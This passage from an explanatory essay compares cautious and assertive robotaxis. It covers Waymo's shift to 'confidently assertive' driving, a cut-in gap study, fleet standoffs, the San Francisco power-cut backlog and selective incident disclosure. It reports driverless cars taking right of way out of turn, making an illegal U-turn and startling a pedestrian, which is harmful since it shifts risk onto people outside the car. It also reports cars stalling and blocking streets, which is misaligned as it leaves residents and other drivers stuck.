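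Waymo has since tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager there, told Bindley that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco. In June, SFist (2025) had reported signs of the change, including cars that began to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing.

Passengers elsewhere have also complained about caution. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders said robotaxis were too slow for anyone in a hurry and often braked hard because they constantly yielded. One pointed out that drivers in Wuhan, China, won't necessarily yield in return. When a robotaxi gives way, its passenger and the drivers behind it lose time.

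Assertiveness shifts some of these burdens to other people. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo had startled him by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Bindley also describes a car that set off from a four-way stop alongside its neighbour instead of waiting its turn, and another that made an illegal U-turn in front of the police. Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck also breaks a rule, but it helps everyone waiting behind, whereas going out of turn takes the right of way from another driver.

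Waymo reports that its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do. The figure doesn't compare its assertive cars with its cautious ones, so it doesn't show whether the change to more assertive driving made the roads safer or more dangerous.

If robotaxis reliably give way, other drivers may learn to take advantage. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in Waymo's published driving records. They compared 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 of a driver cutting in front of a human-driven car nearby. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven car. The difference remained in cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres an hour.

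The study offers two explanations for why drivers accept shorter gaps in front of Waymos. Drivers may be deliberately exploiting a car they expect to brake, or they may have judged correctly that its reliable braking makes a shorter gap safe. Very short gaps, under 5 metres, were however rarer in front of Waymos (9.1 percent against 14.4 percent).

A third possible explanation for the shorter gaps is speed. The cars that cut in front of a Waymo were typically about 7 kilometres an hour faster than the Waymo, compared with about 4 for those cutting in front of human drivers. A faster car pulls away after changing lanes, so it needs less room, and the researchers' speed check did not match cases on this difference in speed. The shorter gaps are therefore consistent with exploitation but do not prove it.

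### Robotaxis that block each other

Cautious cars can also block each other. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. According to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*, two of them appeared to have touched, and the third, coming the other way, stopped when it detected them. Residents could not get out, and a Waymo employee came to the scene. In California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, a company spokesperson confirms the incident and says it happened during a multi-point turn.

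Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a video of two Waymos stuck at a junction until one turned right. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* reports that a dozen or more Waymos piled up in a cul-de-sac after residents put up a sign to slow traffic.

These cars belong to one company, which wants all of them to keep moving, so a conflict of interest between principals can't explain the jams. The Miami standoff looks like the example of two robots in a narrow passage, where identical agents need a rule about who goes first. But a video doesn't show why a car stopped. The jam in San Francisco apparently followed a collision, and the cars in Atlanta may have had trouble interpreting the sign.

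On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. That day, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in traffic for an answer.

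The scarce resource was therefore the capacity to answer the cars' requests. Asking for help makes sense when one car is unsure, but it fails when much of a fleet asks at once, much as Anthropic's agents overwhelmed their job queue. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could act "more decisively". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Making the cars more assertive would not necessarily solve this problem, because somebody would still have to decide which car moves first.

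### Which incidents become public

Field observations can show that a failure happens, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people are more likely to post a video of a robotaxi blocking a street than of two robotaxis passing each other without trouble. The Miami Beach video lasts 21 seconds, and its date is unclear. Both reports of the December standoff in San Francisco rely on the same TikTok account, so they count as one observation.

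This selection can distort a comparison between cautious and assertive agents. A car that waits five seconds too long at every junction may waste more time in a year than one dramatic standoff, but only the standoff makes the news. Assertive driving attracts attention for different reasons, such as a frightened pedestrian or a police stop. A count of news reports before and after Waymo changed its software would therefore reflect what people found worth reporting as much as how the cars behaved.

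Companies also choose what to disclose. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the power cut, but it didn't say how many cars got stuck or for how long, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. Smith argues that Waymo should say much more about what happened in such incidents, what it still doesn't know and when it has made the promised changes.

Staged trials have this problem too, but to a lesser degree. Anthropic classified all 120 runs for each model in the codebase trial, but the 2.4 million queue requests come from a single run that it chose to describe. It also chose which trials to publish. Similarly, the driving records that Alhuraish and colleagues used include ordinary lane changes that nobody would have reported, but Waymo decided which recordings to release. To find out whether more assertive cars serve the public better, researchers would need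 records of every encounter under both versions of the software, including the delays to people outside the car.
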